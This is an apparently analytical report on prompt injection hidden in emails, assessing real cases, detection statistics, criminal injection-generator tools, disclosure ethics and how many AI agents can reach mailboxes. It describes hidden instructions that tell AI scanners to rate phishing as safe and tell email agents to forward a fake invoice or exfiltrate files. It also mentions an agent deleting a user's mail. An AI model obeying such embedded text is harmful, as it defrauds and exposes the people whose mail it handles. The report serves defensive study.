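In one early example, a phishing email from August 2025 warned recipients that their password was about to expire and urged them to confirm it. Cyber Security News' *New Gmail Phishing Attack Uses AI Prompt Injection to Evade Detection* reports that a researcher named Anurag had documented the same phishing chain a week earlier, when it relied on urgency and redirects. The new version also contained hidden text that resembled a prompt for an AI system. In *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection in Email Phishing*, Apostol (2025) treats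 this text as a possible attempt to manipulate automated security analysis. Anurag acknowledged that the attacker's intent was uncertain.

The intent is much clearer in an email sent on 6 September 2025, which the email security firm StrongestLayer analysed. The visible message was presented as an invoice from Booking.com. Hidden text instructed a language model to classify the email as harmless and supplied a reassuring assessment for it to adopt. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* reports that the email also included irrelevant comments in several languages, probably to confuse scanners that check a message's language.

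The attached file exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2022, then downloaded a second file containing similar hidden text. The attacker apparently expected AI tools to inspect the malware as well as the email. StrongestLayer's co-founder Muhammad Rizwan told SC Media that AI security tools often clean their input more thoroughly than general chatbots do, but are vulnerable to the same types of attack. SC Media says the attack bypassed AI scanners, but does not name a scanner it fooled or give the number of emails.

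In May 2026 Bertiger and Wescott, who work for Sublime, described what they called the most common prompt injection the firm was seeing. One of their two examples was a fake cloud-storage renewal notice in which the attacker had hidden the small print of a genuine Adidas newsletter. The other was a fake health insurance announcement with a hidden passage from a romance novel. Neither passage contained instructions for an AI. The attackers hoped the harmless text would lead a filter to classify the whole message as a newsletter or a story. Wescott told IT Brew that attackers were "seeing what they can get away with".

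Bertiger and Wescott think the method could work if the hidden text is rich enough and the other signs of fraud are weak. Sublime caught both messages, the first because of signals such as urgent language, suspicious links and an unfamiliar sender. But two messages that Sublime chose to publish are not enough to estimate how often its filter, or any other, would miss such mail.

These examples also affect how to read the June report that messages aimed at filters made up almost all the prompt injection Sublime was seeing. Scholten and Filar, who wrote it, were referring to the kind of message Bertiger and Wescott had described a month earlier. If prompt injection means text that gives a model instructions, a hidden Adidas newsletter does not count, and there were far fewer real cases than "almost all" suggests. Bertiger and Wescott put the familiar kind, text that orders an AI to misbehave,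 at less than 1%, but do not say whether that is a share of the prompt injection Sublime detects or of some larger body of mail.

Scholten and Filar's own example is harder to classify. It came from a password-stealing campaign that used compromised business accounts and fake notices about shared documents. Below the lure was text made to look like information about the user's open browser tabs, written as though an AI were explaining how it used that information. Scholten and Filar interpret this text as an attempt to make an AI scanner overlook the phishing link. They add that the fake browser data might also have been meant to identify the phishing kit or pass a signal to the phishing page.

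That uncertainty is reasonable, because the passage did not ask for a favourable verdict. It even included a statement that the AI ignores instructions embedded in content, which would protect the AI if taken literally. Scholten and Filar regard this statement as a further manipulation, intended to make the model treat the attacker's text as its own policy, but the text alone does not settle the matter.

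OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) records that Barracuda identified more than a million phishing emails containing hidden harmless text, a technique the firm calls "text salting". This is the largest figure for the technique. According to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's monitor, the emails could bypass both traditional and AI-powered filters. The monitor treats the case as an AI incident partly because the attackers targeted AI security tools and used language models to expand the campaigns. Someone searching such records for attacks on email agents could easily count these emails by mistake, since they targeted security tools rather than agents.

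### Why a large count can mislead

Microsoft encountered a similar problem while developing the prompt injection protection in Defender for Office 365. Its researchers wrote a signature, a rule that flagged every message containing a set of invisible characters that security researchers had made well known as a way to hide instructions for AI.

The first version also matched emails containing the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. After the researchers excluded those, the remaining matches were mostly harmless. They came from email security systems, mailbox providers and researchers who were forwarding or testing messages.

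On 8 February 2026 the signature flagged roughly 21,000 messages. The next day it flagged more than 1.3 million, and the daily total later peaked at 2.37 million. Someone who knew only the signature's purpose could have taken this increase for the start of a huge attack on AI agents.

When Microsoft examined a sample of the messages, it found no hidden instructions to an AI assistant. The senders had put the invisible characters inside financial words such as "funding" to make those words harder for filters to recognise. Recipients saw ordinary-looking offers of business loans and credit. About 96% of the flagged volume came from sender domains with financial names, and most of the rest came from email security systems and personal mailbox providers.

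The signature covered only part of the loan campaign. Another security firm, Fortra, had documented the campaign before the senders began using these characters. Heavy use of them lasted about three months, with a near-complete pause every weekend, and fell sharply after 15 May, but the campaign continued without them. The characters also gave the senders little advantage against Microsoft, which says that other layers of protection, such as checks on the sender's reputation, flagged more than 99% of the messages.

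Microsoft does not give the size of its sample. If it had read 300 messages chosen at random and found no instructions, up to about 1% of the 1.3 million messages, or 13,000, could still have contained them. A number that high is unlikely here because most of the messages came from one campaign with a consistent method, but there could still be a few exceptions.

Rare attacks are difficult to count because false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose one email in a million contains an instruction for an agent, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags one harmless email in 10,000. In 10 million emails, the detector would catch nine of the ten attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be real.

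Darktrace reported in May 2026 that the number of customer deployments showing signs of possible prompt injection had risen by 90% since it began monitoring in late 2025. It did not give the starting number, so the rise could be from 10 to 19 or from 1,000 to 1,900. Nor did it say whether the total was cumulative, in which case it could only go up. Darktrace acknowledges that it can't always attribute a case definitively. Its system scores emails by their density of prompt-like phrases and gives extra weight to signs of concealment, so a high score is a reason to investigate a message but doesn't prove an attack.

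Steve Wilson, who founded and co-chairs OWASP's project on generative AI security, told ReversingLabs that text hidden from the recipient is much easier to detect than prompt injection itself. He recommends first asking why an email contains so much hidden text, then trying to decide whether that text is a malicious prompt. This is good advice for blocking mail, but counting attacks on agents requires finding out what the hidden text was for.

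### Messages aimed at email agents

Barracuda said in its July 2025 *Threat Spotlight* that its analysts had found malicious prompts aimed at AI assistants hidden in harmless-looking emails. But its example was a recently fixed flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is not evidence that criminals had sent such emails.

Barracuda's report of 7 October 2026, as Mascellino describes it, analysed an email that looked like ordinary internal correspondence. The email appeared to come from the same mailbox that received it, used a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score, all of which helped it past filters that rely on a sender's reputation. Its attachment was password-protected, which makes it difficult for a filter to inspect the contents, and the password was in the message. A recipient who opened the attachment risked malware or the theft of their login details.

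The hidden text gave the attacker another chance if the recipient ignored the email. An AI assistant that followed the hidden instructions could describe the email as legitimate or urgent in its summary, encouraging the user to go back and open it. The user would still have to fall for the phishing email, so the hidden text was meant to make an existing fraud more persuasive.

Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino reports no case in which an assistant followed the instructions. Barracuda also described an invoice email that contained hidden instructions for a summarising AI to add a false priority task of changing a supplier's payment details. Mascellino lists this among "real-world examples", but gives no date, recipient or result.

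Sublime observed the best-documented campaign on 22 October and published its findings four days later. The emails were fake invoices for about $88,000 from a cybersecurity company in North America. They mostly went to financial controllers, who oversee a company's accounts, and appeared to come from the chief executive or a co-founder of the controller's own company. A 10% discount that was about to expire pressured the controller to pay quickly.

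The emails also contained the same kind of invisible characters that Microsoft had been tracking, but this time the characters encoded an instruction for an AI agent. According to Trent, the instruction was to forward the email and its attached invoice, unchanged, to an accounts-payable address at the target company. The attacker seems to have researched each company, because the address included a variation of the controller's username.

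The instruction to forward the invoice is the strongest evidence of intent in any of the published cases. It would serve no purpose against an AI mail filter, but an email agent with permission to forward mail could carry it out. The accounts department would then receive the invoice from the controller's real account, which could suggest that the controller had approved it. The invoice might also enter an automated payment process.

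The attack did not require the agent to send anything outside the company, so closing outbound channels, the usual remedy for flaws such as EchoLeak, would not have stopped it. A rule limiting the agent to approved recipients would probably have failed too, since a controller's agent has good reason to email accounts payable. Requiring a person to approve each forwarded message would have offered more protection, if that person recognised the invoice as false.

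Sublime tested the email on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, others included it in their summary, and others identified the injection and advised reporting the message. Trent does not name the models or say how many responded in each way. The models that never mentioned the text may not have received it, because some software removes invisible characters before passing an email to the model. Those that included it in a summary had received the instruction, but the summary could have alerted the user.

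None of these reactions was a successful attack, and Trent does not report that any model forwarded the email. It is unclear whether the models had a tool for forwarding mail. If they did not, the tests would show how models summarise the message but not whether a working agent would obey it.

The main cases from real mail compare as follows:

| Date | Finder | Apparent target | Volume | Known outcome |
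|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Anurag | AI filter, though the intent is uncertain | Unknown | Unknown |
| 6 September 2025 | StrongestLayer | AI filter | Unknown | Unknown |
| Reported May 2026 | Sublime | AI filter, with no instructions | Two examples published | Sublime caught both |
| February to May 2026 | Microsoft | Filters, with no AI instructions in the sample | Up to 2.37 million a day | Other protections flagged over 99% |
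| Reported June 2026 | Sublime | Probably an AI filter | Unknown | Sublime caught the emails |
| Reported July 2026 | Barracuda | Filters, with harmless hidden text | Over 1 million | Able to bypass some filters |
| Reported 7 October 2026 | Barracuda | The recipient and an email agent | Not stated | No victim reported |
| 22 October 2026 | Sublime | The recipient and an email agent | Not stated | Sublime detected it; no victim reported |

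The figures in the millions are all for messages aimed at filters. The two campaigns aimed at agents could have involved a handful of emails or many thousands.

### The missing victims

Darktrace wrote in May that prompt injection had only a handful of documented victims, but did not name them. Its statement covers all kinds of prompt injection, so it does not show that any of the victims were attacked through an email agent.

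Darktrace gives two early examples of the threat, ShadowLeak and HashJack. ShadowLeak was a demonstration by Radware with no known victim, but Darktrace describes it as though criminals had been sending the emails. HashJack, a technique from November 2025, uses the address of a genuine website to mislead AI browser assistants. Darktrace names no victim of HashJack either, so neither example can account for the "handful".

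A real victim might be hard to recognise. If a company had paid the $88,000 invoice after its controller's agent forwarded it, the loss would have looked like ordinary business email compromise. The email impersonated an executive, and an employee or a payment system would have sent the money. Investigators would have had to examine the original message for hidden text, then check the agent's records to see whether it had followed the instruction.

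The evidence needed to link a malicious email to an agent's later actions is often split between companies. An email security firm can inspect the message but may not be able to see what the customer's agent did afterwards. The agent's vendor may have that record without knowing that the message was malicious. Microsoft is better placed than most because it runs both Defender and Copilot, so it could in principle make the link.

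### How much the sceptics' evidence is worth

In May, Bertiger and Wescott wrote that prompt injection against agents managing a mailbox was "mostly proof of concept". They did not expect to see much of it in real mail until such agents became common. Sublime's discovery in October shows that at least one attacker had already tried it, but a single campaign of unknown size does not contradict their assessment.

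They also suggest that direct orders to AI are scarce because developers know about prompt injection and routinely defend against it, so attackers change tactics. This is less convincing for email agents. Wu and colleagues eventually hijacked every application they tested, and two of the ReLeak attacks on Copilot remained possible until November 2026. Good defences therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Attackers may have stayed away because there were too few agents to be worth the effort.

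Proofpoint explained this by saying that deceiving people is still profitable. In September, Microsoft (2026) described one such campaign, which sent more than a million emails. The attacker posed as the target company's chief executive and asked the accounts department to pay nearly $50,000. A forged invoice and an email thread with the software company ServiceNow made the request look genuine. The fraud depended on persuading employees and did not need an email agent.

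Sublime's invoice campaign used almost the same story and added an instruction for AI. This weakens Proofpoint's argument, because the attacker did not have to choose between deceiving people and manipulating agents. Adding hidden text to a fraudulent email takes little extra work, so it can be worthwhile even if only a few recipients have an agent that might obey it. The text may also make the email easier to catch, as it did in Sublime's case, which gives criminals some reason to leave it out. Criminals can now also buy tools that add such text. eSecurity Planet's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that Proofpoint found them on offer in July.

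Commenting on Forcepoint's August test of an email summariser, Wilson said there were signs that attackers were experimenting. But Wilson had seen no evidence that prompt injection had become "a routine, large-scale email attack technique". Wilson leads the OWASP project that ranks prompt injection as the greatest risk to applications using language models, and so has no obvious reason to play it down.

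Wilson also pointed out that Johann Rehberger had demonstrated attacks on Copilot through emails and documents in 2024. Criminals have therefore had about two years to copy a publicly known idea. If the method were easy and reliably profitable, more real cases should have appeared by now. The small number of known cases is evidence against widespread use, provided that defenders can recognise the attacks.

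Email filters may be missing some prompt injections. Darktrace explains that an email meant only for an agent need not contain a link, an attachment or any attempt to persuade the recipient, which are the signs that most email security looks for. Both October campaigns also included a conventional fraud, which gave filters more to detect. Unlike EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, neither tried to copy private mail to an outside server. Criminals may not be attempting such thefts, or their emails may be too inconspicuous for filters to find.

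The companies that reported these cases all sell email security, which affects what they look for and publish. Sublime Security's page about prompt injection lists an article from 21 October on stopping such attacks so that companies can safely use AI agents in the inbox. The next day, Sublime's own detection system for email prompt injection detected the invoice campaign. The timing doesn't suggest that the campaign was invented. But a firm that builds a detector for a particular attack will probably find cases that it would previously have classed as ordinary fraud, so an increase in reports may partly reflect better detection.

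Companies with a commercial interest don't always exaggerate the danger to agents. In May Sublime played down such attacks, while emphasising the hidden text aimed at products like its own. Barracuda acknowledged that it did not state the extent of the October campaign it described. The more serious problem is that none of these firms has published how many emails it searched, how many contained instructions for an agent and how many of those instructions an agent followed. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate how often email agents encounter attacks, let alone how often the attacks succeed.

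### Comparison with web pages

According to eSecurity Planet, attackers can put instructions for agents in a web page's visible content, its hidden elements and the text descriptions of its images. One example Barracuda described in October was altered online documentation for programmers. A coding assistant that read it could have added a line of code that leaked login details.

Public web pages are easier to study than private mail. Researchers can search many pages without permission, and others can check the same pages while they remain online. Only the people and companies with access to a mailbox can examine its messages, so outsiders usually rely on the samples that security firms choose to release. Published cases could therefore make the web look more dangerous than email simply because more people can search it.

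Email also lets an attacker choose the recipient and refer to that person's job, manager and company, whereas a malicious page can reach many agents but only if they visit it. The October invoice emails depended on this targeting, because their hidden instruction would have made little sense to an agent outside the company that received them.

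## Attack tools on sale and in public

Criminals can now rent software that writes prompt injection emails. In July 2026 Proofpoint reported advertisements for it on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. Whether the software works is much less clear. The ideas behind it were already available for free in published research.

### The tools Proofpoint found

The sellers offered generators for emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Proofpoint published examples of all four, and each was an attempt to steal data:

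| Generator | What the example looked like | What it told an agent to do |
|---|---|---|
| Email | A request for financial data | Upload sensitive files |
| PDF | A non-disclosure agreement | Email spreadsheets to an outside address |
| Calendar invitation | A meeting with an agenda | Upload data to the attacker, then delete the instruction |
| Web page | An online advertisement | Take passwords from the user's files |

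Proofpoint doubted that the PDF would work as the seller intended, because an agent might never process the part of the file that held the instruction. A virus-scanning service did not flag the file, which contained no malware. Tarre (2026) reports in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* that it is unclear how consistently agents would process any of these hidden instructions.

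The calendar invitation looks more practical. It appeared in the recipient's Outlook calendar before they accepted it, much like the invitations that Nassi and colleagues used against Gemini in 2025. Criminals' earlier malicious invitations required the victim to click a link, but this one needs only an agent that summarises the calendar.

Proofpoint had not seen criminals use hidden text in this way regularly or at large scale. It does not say how many sellers or subscribers there were, or whether it tested the samples on a working agent. Three months later, in October, Barracuda and Sublime reported campaigns that used real emails containing instructions for agents. Those instructions supported conventional fraud rather than file theft, and there is no known link between the campaigns and the tools on sale.

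Proofpoint suggests that criminals have been slow to adopt these attacks because deceiving people still works well, though it calls this explanation "speculation". Later evidence fits it. Malwarebytes' *AI-powered phishkit arms criminals with account-hijacking tools in 10 minutes* (2026) describes a kit that helps criminals produce convincing fake login pages and scam messages, which shows that developers of criminal tools were still using AI to target people in October. Proofpoint expects more criminals to attack AI systems once more of those systems are worth attacking.

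### The wider market for criminal AI

Most criminals who buy AI services want help with their own work. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (June 2026) lists typical uses such as drafting phishing messages, forging documents, fixing code and sorting through stolen data. It describes six families of tools, none of which is built to insert instructions into someone else's agent. The generators Proofpoint found a month later are a small and unusual part of this market.

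According to Rapid7, most of the services are jailbroken commercial models, modified versions of models that anyone can download, or new interfaces for existing ones. Some are useful to criminals, while others are public models renamed and sold at an inflated price. Many disappear quickly. *AI-as-a-service* (Sandle, 2026) described a similar pattern in late October, with criminals sharing tools, prompts and access to expand familiar kinds of fraud instead of developing AI themselves.

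The sellers' business practices are more mature than their products. Rapid7 found subscriptions and private support channels, with entry-level access for a few dozen dollars and professional services for thousands. By comparison, $150 a month is modest. Rapid7 warns that these prices change quickly because of fraud, rebranding and police action.

Criminals also trade in stolen accounts for legitimate AI services. Rapid7 considers this an overlooked danger because a company's AI account may hold uploaded files, customer data and internal summaries. If the account is connected to a mailbox, a thief might simply ask the assistant for the mail, with no need for prompt injection. This could be another reason demand for injection tools has been slow to develop.

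### What an advertisement proves

Advertisements show only that sellers expect demand, but criminals do buy AI services. In February 2026 a forum user posted what they said was the customer database of a website selling a criminal chatbot, with details of more than 19,000 users. The security firm SOCRadar thinks such sites probably offer either a jailbroken model under a new name or nothing at all. If so, the number of users is a poor guide to a product's quality.

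Even a satisfied buyer would prove little about how often an injection tool works, because a tool that almost always failed could still be worth buying. Suppose a criminal uses one to support fake invoices for $88,000, the amount in the campaign Sublime found. At $150 a month, the subscription would pay for itself if it had a 0.17% chance each month of producing one extra payment. A tool that regularly produced such payments would be strangely cheap at that price, unless the seller was trying to attract its first customers.

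Claims about what criminal AI tools can do are hard to check from outside. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (August 2026) makes this point about an attack-planning service whose advertised sample was detailed and specific. Sophos' *AI in the underground* found sellers using AI as a marketing label, in one case for a long-established hacking tool now connected to a language model. A seller's sample is also likely to show the tool at its best. Proofpoint's PDF is an exception, since even the sample looked doubtful.

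A customer's complaint is better evidence that a tool is being used than any advertisement. Trellix followed one seller of software for disguising malware and, within five weeks, saw regular updates, a public review and a dispute over support. Proofpoint describes no reviews of the injection generators or complaints about them.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for signs that attack tools were being used in discussions on criminal forums that anyone can join. Their main sample contained 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025, of which they analysed about 3,200 closely. Members often asked for free access to criminal chatbots, but the researchers found no significant evidence of anyone using one successfully. They also found no notable discussion of complex prompt attacks, or of practical ways to exploit the language models that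 companies had adopted. In a further sample, running to 10 July 2026, members who discussed agents mostly wanted to automate their own dull tasks.

In a quote from late 2025, one member was reluctant to launch an attack because bots might collect the text without processing it. The study does not identify the attack, but Proofpoint saw the same problem in the PDF.

Proofpoint's evidence came from closed forums that Hughes and colleagues could not see, so these findings do not contradict it. The open forums may also be getting less informative. SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026) reports that the security firm Flashpoint found criminal AI toolkits mentioned in more than 22 million posts in the first half of the year, but that much of the tooling had since disappeared from public view. Hughes and colleagues argue that a useful new method normally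 leads to a market in related tools and services. The generators could be the start of such a market, or the sellers could be offering them before any method works.

Interest is growing, though the best available figure is broad. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a count by the security firm Bitsight across 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026. Combined mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools, rose by 67%, while AI discussion as a whole rose by 45%. The 67% figure does not separate prompt injection from the other two topics, and people who mention agents may want to use them rather than attack them.

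Hughes and colleagues also caution that security companies have a clear incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. Proofpoint, which sells email security, predicts that organisations will soon encounter these techniques, but it openly says that it has seen little use of them. That admission makes its account more credible than a warning alone would be.

### Demonstrations, datasets and testing kits

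Attackers can learn a great deal about how to attack email agents from public sources. Researchers publish demonstrations that explain how a particular product failed, as well as datasets of attack messages, often with a record of which ones succeeded. Testing kits automatically send prepared attacks to an agent and record its response.

Published write-ups, datasets and testing kits each save an attacker some work. EchoLeak took months of research, but anyone could read how it worked in an afternoon. A dataset gives a beginner examples to imitate or to give to a language model, as Abdelnabi and colleagues did to generate new attack emails. A testing kit lets someone who barely understands an attack check whether it works on their own copy of a product.

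Public research matters to criminals because they produce little of their own. Hughes and colleagues write that new kinds of attack come mostly from universities, security companies and governments, and rarely from the criminal underground, which lacks the money, skills and organisation to develop them. Criminals are better at adapting existing technology and building a business around it. A $150 subscription to a generator would be a typical example.

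Public material can also reach criminal forums quickly. On 9 April 2026, a user of the social network X described a program for disguising malware and linked to its public code. Sophos found that the administrator of a criminal forum described the same program in almost identical words a day later. Another forum member recommended a free, legitimate security-testing assistant for malicious use. Neither tool was for prompt injection, but there is no reason to think injection tools would spread differently.

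A copied attack may not work, however. Stevens reports in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* that the early jailbreak prompts criminals shared often failed, although some users have since built repeatable methods and test them on several models. Published email injections also stop working once a vendor closes the channel they used. Chang and colleagues found that injected text tuned to one embedding model may fail against another.

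Defenders use the same public material. In January 2025, Willison described how Google tested its own systems against prompt injection, using techniques that included one adapted from a December 2023 jailbreaking paper. Entries from the email competition exposed weaknesses in GPT-5 that earlier tests had missed. Filter developers also need realistic examples, since a filter tested only on crude attacks will probably miss better ones.

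Some demonstrations also serve as advertising. Darktrace's *Testing a Prompt injection Attack Against an Enterprise AI Agent* (August 2026) describes an email that contained a hidden instruction but no malware or malicious links. Darktrace's own email product identified it. The test supports the view that conventional warning signs are not enough, but Darktrace chose both the attack and the defence, so the test provides little evidence of how the product would perform against an attack email chosen by someone else.

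### Whether to publish working examples

The first argument for publishing an attack is that people at risk need to know about it to protect themselves. This was Måløy's reason for disclosing the Word attack early. Publication also puts pressure on vendors and lets outsiders check whether a fix works. A vendor that tests its own product in private has less reason to reveal that a fix has failed.

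A working example lets others repeat the experiment instead of relying on the researcher's description. It also helps developers of other products with the same weakness, who might not recognise it from a summary. Keeping an example secret does not stop a capable attacker from finding the method independently. Secrecy may also delay attackers less than it once did, since Cato used AI agents to help find the ReLeak flaws and criminals can use similar agents.

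The main argument against publishing attack examples is that prompt injection has no complete fix. Researchers can wait for an ordinary software flaw to be repaired, then publish with little risk to anyone who has installed the repair. But a published prompt injection may still work on the repaired product, or on another one, with only small changes. It could also help people who could not write one themselves, who are the customers the generators seem designed for.

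There is little evidence so far that publication has led to many attacks. In April 2026 Google reported that it had searched Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month, for phrases typical of prompt injection. It used Gemini to judge the intent of each match and had people review the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, many of them in research papers and articles about prompt injection. The real attempts included pranks, efforts to promote a business and a few crude attempts to steal data. Google found no significant use of the data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

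Google's findings are reassuring but limited, because it searched web pages, not email, and a search that starts from well-known phrases is more likely to miss an unusual attack than a crude one. The number of malicious cases also rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents become more valuable targets and criminals use AI to reduce their costs.

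Proofpoint's discovery a few months later shows that ideas from research were reaching criminals. Researchers had predicted that attackers would hide text in messages and documents, and Proofpoint confirmed that criminals were testing this. Public demonstrations of calendar attacks also came before the invitation generator. But a conference talk or news article can convey ideas this general. If the sellers needed only the idea, researchers would not have stopped them by withholding the exact text used in the research attacks.

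Withholding the text still makes sense for more elaborate attacks, where the wording is the difficult part. Zhang and colleagues' attack on memory, for example, needed emails written by a specially trained model to work against GPT-5.4. That model would help a criminal far more than a description of the experiment would.

Researchers can also share dangerous material without making it public. Hughes and colleagues used more than 100 million forum posts and messages that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre provides to academics under a licence. A similar arrangement for attack emails would let established researchers test products and check one another's results, but independent developers, who build many of the email agents on public code sites, might struggle to get access.

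The decision should also depend on how the vendor delivers a fix. Microsoft repaired the ReLeak flaws on its own servers, so every customer had the fix before Cato published. The flaws that Wu and colleagues reported in publicly available applications were still unfixed when their study appeared, and nobody can update every copy of such software at once. A working example of those flaws would therefore have been much more useful to a criminal than one of ReLeak.

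## How many agents have access to mailboxes

There is no public count of AI agents that can read a mailbox. The closest figure is for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which had more than 30 million paid seats in July 2026. Google's AI summaries may be available to more than a billion Gmail users, but that feature does not send mail. There is no reliable figure for agents that can send or delete mail without asking the user, which are the ones an attacker could do the most damage with.

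Proofpoint and Sublime's analysts both expect attacks to become more common as agents do. Adoption figures are hard to use as a measure of the threat, though, because companies report different things. Depending on the product, a company may publish the number of people it has offered a feature, the seats customers pay for, the people who used it in a month, or the agents on a list.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot

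In October 2025 Microsoft reported 900 million monthly users of the AI features in all its products and 150 million monthly users of its Copilots, which include assistants for programming, health and consumers. Three months later it reported 15 million paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats, the first time it had disclosed that number. Someone could cite any of these figures as Copilot's adoption, though the largest is 60 times the smallest.

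Paid seats are the best guide to mailbox access, because Microsoft 365 Copilot searches the user's mail to answer questions. The number doubled in six months:

| Date | Paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | 15 million |
| April 2026 | 20 million |
| July 2026 | Over 30 million |
| October 2026 | No new figure |

*Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026) points out that the January figure excluded consumer subscriptions. The figure also excluded business customers who used Copilot Chat without a paid seat, who were said to number "multiples more".

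A company may pay for seats that nobody uses. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported in April that many customers were paying 20% to 40% less than the list price of $30 a month, and a company that buys at a discount may not yet have decided how to use the product. *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026) adds that large deals tend to close in the last quarter of Microsoft's financial year, when the number of seats rose by ten million.

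Microsoft's figures also suggest heavy use. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that average weekly engagement with Copilot matched that of Outlook and Teams. Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) records that by October daily users had increased more than fivefold in a year. Microsoft did not give the number of users, so outsiders cannot work it out from the growth rate.

The 30 million Copilot seats are a small share of all paid Microsoft 365 seats. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros estimated in July that Microsoft 365 had 464 million paid seats and that about 6.5% of them included Copilot. *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) reports that the total had reached 470 million by October. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) notes that Microsoft gave no new Copilot user numbers that month. Microsoft did report millions of paid seats for E7, a more expensive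 licence that includes Copilot, but adding those to the 30 million could count the same people twice.

The number of mailboxes Copilot can read could be higher or lower than the number of seats. Some seats may have no regular user, but one seat can expose several mailboxes because Copilot can read any shared mailbox that its user has permission to open.

### Agents that companies build

Microsoft's largest count of agents comes from Agent 365, a service that companies use to register and control their agents. It had nearly 40 million registered agents in July 2026, two months after its launch, and more than 50 million in October. Many of the first 40 million presumably existed before the service did, so the count grew partly because companies registered agents they already had.

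The agents in July belonged to "tens of thousands of companies", an average of between 400 and 2,000 per company. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros asks how many do useful work and how many are experiments. Registered agents also can't necessarily read mail. Levi Strauss, a customer Microsoft mentioned in July, has more than 1,000 agents for particular areas of its business, and an agent that checks stock levels, for example, doesn't need a mailbox.

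Earlier figures covered agents made with particular tools. Cloud Wars reported that customers had created three million agents in one financial year, apparently the one ending in June 2025, using SharePoint and Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents with little or no programming. According to Neowin's *Microsoft Q2 2026*, more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies had at least one active agent built with Copilot Studio or the simpler Agent Builder. Comparing the three million with the 50 million would exaggerate the growth, because the three million covers two tools in one year and the 50 million covers a whole register.

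In October Microsoft said that its Work IQ service makes the information in Microsoft 365, including emails and meetings, available to "every agentic workload". Nearly 60,000 customers were using Work IQ or its two sister services, 25% more than in the previous quarter. Companies could therefore give any agent they build on Microsoft's platform access to mail without much extra work, though the customer figure does not show how many agents have that access.

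### Gmail and Gemini

Articles about Gmail's AI features often quote its total of about 3 billion users, but that figure counts everyone with an account, whether or not they have the AI features. In *Google's guru of Gmail says there are 3 different types of AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Blake Barnes, who manages Gmail, describes a plan to make it a "personal and proactive inbox assistant" for all of these users, but Google has introduced the features by country, language and subscription.

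The first rollout came in January 2026, when Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* announced free summaries of long email threads and free tools for drafting messages and suggesting replies. Users needed a paid subscription to ask questions about their whole inbox. These features launched first in the United States and in English.

Google later extended the summaries worldwide in eight languages. eWeek's *Google Rolls Out Gmail ‘AI Summaries’ to 1B+ Users Worldwide* estimated that roughly 1.5 billion people could receive them, based on Gmail's total number of users and the languages covered. Far fewer may have seen one, since Gmail offers summaries mainly on long threads and many people receive few of those.

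AI Inbox, which reads incoming mail and picks out tasks and urgent messages, has a smaller audience. Google first released it to selected testers. By May it was available to subscribers to Ultra, Google's most expensive plan, and The Next Web's *Google wants you to talk to your Gmail inbox* (2026) reported that Google was extending it to the cheaper Pro and Plus plans.

Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) reports 950 million monthly users of the Gemini app. This figure includes everyone who used the app for any purpose, but Gemini can work with a person's mail only after that person has connected Gmail to it.

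### ChatGPT, Claude and self-run agents

ChatGPT and Claude can also access a mailbox through a connector. There appears to be no public figure, from either company or an independent survey, for how many people have connected a mailbox. Total user counts would be a poor substitute, since people can use both assistants without connecting any outside account.

Self-run agents are even harder to count. People install OpenClaw on their own computers, so there are no seats to add up. A count of downloads would include people who tried it once, and wouldn't show which of them had given it access to a mailbox. At least some users do give it access, such as Summer Yue, whose OpenClaw agent began deleting mail from her main inbox in February.

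OpenClaw has also spread beyond enthusiasts. In July Microsoft told investors that it had introduced Autopilots, its name for autonomous agents that work for long periods, including an always-on personal agent powered by OpenClaw. Microsoft promised "full enterprise compliance" for these agents, but that does not establish whether they need a person's approval to send mail.

### What the products can do, and who turns them on

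The most common products have the least power over mail. The table runs from products that only read it to those that can act on their own.

| Product | What it can do with mail | Who turns it on |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail thread summaries | Summarise | On by default for some users |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Search, summarise and answer questions | The employer, by buying a seat |
| Gmail drafting tools | Write drafts for the user to send | On by default for many users |
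| Gemini Spark | Search, label, draft, reply and forward, with approval before sending | The user, with a paid subscription |
| OpenClaw | Anything the user permits, including sending and deleting without approval | The user, by installing it |

People Matters' *Google rolls out Gemini AI features in Gmail, with opt-out by default* reports that some Gmail users received the new features automatically and had to opt out if they did not want them. eWeek describes a setting that turns the features off, but warns that this has trade-offs. Many people will therefore have an AI system reading their mail without having decided to use one.

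In a business account the administrator has more control, but may make the decision only once. In July 2026 Google released a Gmail feature that revises a draft according to the user's instructions (Google, 2026). It was on by default wherever the administrator had already enabled Gemini in Gmail and given Google's Workspace Intelligence access to Gmail, so an administrator who had approved both settings for earlier features got this one without making a new decision. Revising a draft is a modest ability, but Google could add more powerful ones by default in the same way.

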